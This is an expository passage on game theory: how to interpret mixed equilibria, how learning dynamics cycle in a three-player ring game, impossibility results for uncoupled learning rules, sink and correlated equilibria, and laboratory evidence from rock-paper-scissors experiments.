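John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that players only appear to randomise. Suppose each player in matching pennies gets a small bonus for showing heads. The bonus is as likely to be negative as positive, and only that player knows it. In one equilibrium, each player shows heads if the bonus is positive and tails if it is negative. Each player strictly prefers their own choice, but the other player is equally likely to show heads or tails as far as they can tell. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, every mixed equilibrium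 is the limit of equilibria like this one as the private differences shrink to zero. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (1992), Fudenberg and Kreps use the same idea to explain how players might learn a mixed equilibrium. The main objection is that suitable private differences have to exist. If the same two people play every day and their bonuses never change, each soon learns what the other will do.

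Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995) interpreted the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium as the other players' beliefs about what a player will do. Each player chooses a definite action, so nobody has to randomize. With two players, these beliefs form an equilibrium if each player knows the other's payoffs and beliefs and knows that the other is rational. With three or more, two players might disagree about the third, so Aumann and Brandenburger also assume that the players start from the same prior beliefs and that their current beliefs are common knowledge. This interpretation removes the indifference problem, but it gives the analyst a forecast of beliefs, not actions. For example, both players in matching pennies might show heads every time, even though each thinks the other is equally likely to show tails.

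The probabilities can also represent shares of a population. If many pairs of people play matching pennies, half of those in each role might always show heads and half always tails. Nobody then needs to randomise or gains by switching. But indifference alone does not bring the shares back to one half if they drift, so this interpretation depends on how people adapt.

### Three players who each want to differ

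The one-way ring of three rebels, where each player wants to differ from the one before, is a good test. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and is satisfied half the time.

Suppose instead that one dissatisfied player at a time switches to a best reply. If all three start with the same action, the first switch leaves two players alike and one different. From then on, exactly one player is dissatisfied at any time, and play goes through six profiles in a fixed order:

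| Actions of players 1, 2 and 3 | Dissatisfied player, who switches next |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | player 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | player 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | player 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | player 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | player 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | player 3, which leads back to 0, 1, 0 |

Each player is dissatisfied in two of the six profiles. If the profiles last equally long, each player is satisfied 2/3 of the time, compared with 1/2 in equilibrium. If player 1 takes twice as long to react as the others, player 1 does worse and is dissatisfied half the time, while the others are each dissatisfied a quarter of the time. But at every moment two of the three players are satisfied, however slowly anyone reacts.

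When the profiles last equally long, each player still chooses 0 half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. An observer can distinguish the cycle from the equilibrium by recording the players' actions jointly, because all three players choose the same action a quarter of the time in equilibrium and never on the cycle.

### Players who learn from the past

In fictitious play, each player chooses a best reply to how often the others have taken each action so far, which is less crude than replying only to their latest actions. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play need not lead to equilibrium, using a game with two players and three strategies each. James Jordan found a simpler example in 1993, the ring of three with its direction reversed.

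Under fictitious play, the ring goes through the same six profiles, but each lasts about as long as the previous two together, so the durations grow by a factor of about 1.6 each time. This happens because a player switches actions only when the previous player's overall frequency of choosing 0 crosses one half, which takes longer as the history grows. Each player's overall frequency of choosing 0 keeps swinging between about 19% and 81%, so the averages do not converge. In matching pennies, by contrast, the actions cycle through four profiles and the averages converge to equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes cycles of length four as a special case in this respect.

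Players can also earn higher payoffs by learning than they would in equilibrium. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) studies a ring of three players in which a player who differs gets 1 for heads and *M* for tails. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/(*M* + 1), and the three payoffs add up to 3*M*/(*M* + 1), which is always less than 3. On the six-profile cycle, they add up to *M* + 1. For *M* = 9, the total is 2.7 in equilibrium and 10 on the cycle.

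The players in this model follow the replicator dynamic, under which each gradually shifts probability towards actions that earn more than the player's current average. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if *M* is at least 7, play approaches the six-profile cycle from almost every starting point at which all the players use both actions. The exception is when all three start with exactly the same probabilities, in which case their probabilities stay equal and approach the equilibrium.

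The opposite happens in some other games. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier work by Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta in which players who keep switching to best replies end up far worse off than in any equilibrium.

The proof for the ring is long and requires the condition on *M*. Biggar and Papadimitriou have since shown that the exact payoffs don't matter when profitable changes lead round a single cycle of profiles and never out of it. Such a cycle attracts nearby play under the replicator dynamic, and it is also stable when players continually move towards best replies. An analyst who knows only the players' rankings can therefore predict the cycle in the ring of three.

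### Why no simple rule always reaches equilibrium

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth uncoupled learning rule guarantees convergence to equilibrium, even for games very close to the ring of three, all of which have only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. This class is broad, and the proof does not assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

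The proof uses the fact that each player's equilibrium probability depends on someone else's payoffs. Suppose we change player 2's payoffs slightly, so that in equilibrium player 1 chooses 0 with probability 0.51 and the others stay at 1/2. A rule that reaches this equilibrium must let player 1 stay at 0.51 when the others are at 1/2. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also let player 1 do this in the original game.

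The same argument applies to every probability close to 1/2 and to all three players. If one player drifts away from 1/2, that player's own rule does not correct the drift, so any correction has to come through the other players. The rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink near the equilibrium therefore add up to zero, so the disturbances cannot all shrink, which convergence would require.

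The theorem covers only deterministic rules that depend on current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell (2005) show that uncoupled players who randomise and recall only the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in games that have one. Some uncoupled rules lead to Nash equilibrium in every finite game. However, Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, proves that players have no incentive to adopt such a rule. A player whose opponent uses one does better by teaching that opponent, and can secure at least the payoff from publicly committing to a strategy first.

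Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the condition that rules be uncoupled. They consider all continuous deterministic rules that keep players at an equilibrium once they are there, and give a two-player game for which no such rule converges. A rule converges, in their sense, if some continuous measure of distance from equilibrium falls whenever players are not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

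The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. If a convergent rule existed, it would continuously map the whole space of mixed profiles into a thin band around the loop. This is topologically impossible because the band has a hole and the space does not. The result also holds for approximate equilibria. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) find numerically that it holds for errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

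This theorem is less relevant here than its generality suggests, because six of the nine profiles in the game used to prove it are pure equilibria. For games whose equilibria are isolated, such as the ring of three, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that does converge, by selecting an equilibrium in advance and moving the players straight towards it. But someone must first find that equilibrium, which requires knowing everyone's payoffs and has no known fast method in general. The ring is small enough to solve easily, so the main obstacle there is that players do not know one another's payoffs.

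### Forecasting a set of profiles

When play may not settle on a single profile, an analyst can try to forecast a set of profiles instead. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles in which players, making profitable changes one at a time, can get from any profile to any other but can never leave the set. Without ties in payoffs, a pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one profile. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, note that we can compute sink equilibria in time almost linear in the size of the payoff table, although this table is enormous in a large network game.

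In the ring of three, the only sink equilibrium is the set of six profiles on the cycle. The forecast is much weaker for the seven-position game. If we follow all strictly profitable changes in its table of sixteen profiles, the only sink equilibrium contains thirteen profiles, which together produce all four outcomes. If we also follow changes that leave the player's payoff the same, as Biggar and Papadimitriou do, the sink equilibrium contains all sixteen.

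To say more, we have to specify how the players adapt. Suppose that after each play of the seven-position game, the player who can gain switches to a best reply, chosen at random if there are several. The table compares the long-run frequencies of the outcomes with their probabilities in the mixed equilibrium calculated earlier.

| Outcome | Mixed equilibrium | Repeated best replies |
|---|---|---|
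| *a1* | 31% | 27% |
| *a2* | 5% | 19% |
| *a3* | 63% | 31% |
| *c* (endless play) | 0.6% | 23% |

Endless play is about forty times as common with repeated best replies as with the other model, so an estimate of how often a negotiation will stall depends heavily on which model is used.

Gradual learning can also leave a sink equilibrium. Every set that attracts play under the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium. Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras had suggested that the correspondence is one-to-one, but Biggar and Papadimitriou disprove this. Suppose two players can each gain by switching strategies at some profile in a sink equilibrium. If one switches first, the other may no longer want to. But learners can start shifting probability at the same time, so they sometimes both switch and reach a profile outside the sink equilibrium.

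Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, study a wider class of learning rules, in which players respond to the total payoff each action would have earned so far. If a set consists of every combination of certain actions for each player, it attracts nearby play exactly when no player has a reason to leave it. For other sets, preferences may not be enough to predict whether nearby play is attracted. In one three-player game, profitable changes never lead out of a certain set of profiles, but play that starts close to the set drifts away. Their results also imply that in the seven-position game, these rules have no attracting region smaller than the whole strategy space, because all the game's profiles are connected by changes that don't reduce the payoff of the player making them.

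### Correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. No player gains by disobeying if the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, so every finite game has a correlated equilibrium.

For the ring of three, the mediator can pick one of the six profiles on the cycle uniformly at random. A player told to choose 0 knows that three profiles are possible. The preceding player chooses 1 in two of them, so obeying succeeds with probability 2/3 and disobeying with probability 1/3. The players get the same average result as on the cycle, without taking turns switching.

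Correlated equilibrium also gives a forecast that holds for many ways of playing. In the ring, a player who follows the recommendations must be satisfied at least half the time, since otherwise the opposite action would be better after some recommendation. Two players are satisfied whenever the three actions are not all the same, and nobody is satisfied when they are. All three actions can therefore be the same at most a quarter of the time. The Nash equilibrium is exactly at this limit, with each player satisfied half the time, so no correlated equilibrium is worse for any player.

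This limit holds even without a mediator. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned on average by playing the best single action in every round so far. In the ring, at least one of a player's two actions would always have satisfied them at least half the time. If every player's regret approaches zero, each is therefore satisfied at least half the time in the long run, and all three actions are the same at most a quarter of the time. Regret approaches zero under the replicator dynamic and many standard learning algorithms. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules converge to correlated equilibria in general, but no smooth uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

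The disadvantage is that a game may have very many correlated equilibria. Kleinberg and colleagues note that one can contrive a no-regret algorithm that leads to any of them, so low regret alone does not determine which one the players will approach.

### What people do in experiments

In *An experimental study of information and mixed-strategy play*, Mukherji, McCabe and Runkle (2000) tested three-person matching pennies in the laboratory. The data were consistent with the mixed equilibrium when players could see one another's actions and knew all the payoffs, but the researchers rejected that equilibrium when players had incomplete information about payoffs. This fits the theory of uncoupled rules, in which players also lack information about one another's payoffs.

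Most of the evidence on cycling comes from rock-paper-scissors, another game with no pure equilibrium. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students into sixty groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds for money, with new random pairs in every round. A tie paid 1, a loss paid 0, and a win paid between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group.

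On average, players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium frequencies of one third each. But the groups tended to cycle from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to scissors and back to rock, whereas independent randomising would produce no consistent direction. They completed about five to nine cycles in 300 rounds, depending on the payoff for winning, and cycling was statistically significant at all five payoff levels.

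Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to how players responded to the previous round. Winners tended to repeat their action. When a win paid at least 2, losers tended to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent. A model with these habits predicts between 0.017 and 0.035 cycles per round, close to the observed 0.018 to 0.031. However, they estimated the habits from the same data, so the model has not yet forecast the behaviour of a new group.

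Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, let people adjust their choices almost continuously. In eleven sessions, groups of eight played against their group's average choices, while an on-screen coloured map showed what each mixture of strategies would currently earn. All the games had the same mixed equilibrium, with probabilities 25%, 25% and 50%, but theory predicts that learning will approach it in one game and cycle around it in the others.

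With continuous adjustment, cycles persisted even in the game where theory predicts that they die out. They were larger in the unstable games, and they changed direction when Cason and colleagues reversed the order in which the actions beat one another. The equilibrium predicted average play better than assuming that each action is played a third of the time. Where learning theory predicts a cycle with a different average (about 24%, 31% and 45% in one unstable game), that average was even more accurate.

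In an earlier experiment, *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) tried to separate the two predictions more sharply by adding a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, players choose Dumb half the time, but in the unstable version of the game, a learning cycle avoids it altogether. The data were noisy, and in the unstable game with high payoffs, the cycle's average fitted them only slightly better than the equilibrium did.

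It is less clear whether people cycle when everyone chooses at the same moment in separate rounds. Cason and colleagues found weak cycles or none under these conditions in 2013. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) attributes this to two mathematical mistakes in how they counted cycles, and reports significant cycles after correcting them. Wang and colleagues also found cycles in their later experiment, which used separate rounds.

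### When equilibrium is still a good forecast

The strongest reason to forecast with an equilibrium is that players who learn of the forecast have no reason to depart from it. A forecast of cycling lacks this property. Suppose player 1 in the ring of three works out when player 3 is about to switch, and switches at the same moment. Player 1 is then always satisfied, while players 2 and 3 are each dissatisfied half the time, which gives them a reason to look ahead too. In any completely predictable sequence, someone matches the player before them in every round and could have avoided it, whereas the mixed equilibrium has no pattern for anyone to exploit.

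If learning settles down, we should also still expect it to settle at an equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou point out that if the replicator dynamic converges to a single point from a start where players use all their strategies, that point must be a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell list several kinds of game in which uncoupled rules converge to equilibrium, including two-player games with opposed interests and two-player potential games. Even when people's choices cycle, the experiments show that equilibrium can predict their average behaviour fairly well.

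For a game with a token, the analyst should also check whether the players ignore the route the token has taken. If they remember the route, even the seven-position game has pure equilibria. The analyst can then forecast definite plans, but still has to find out which equilibrium the players expect.
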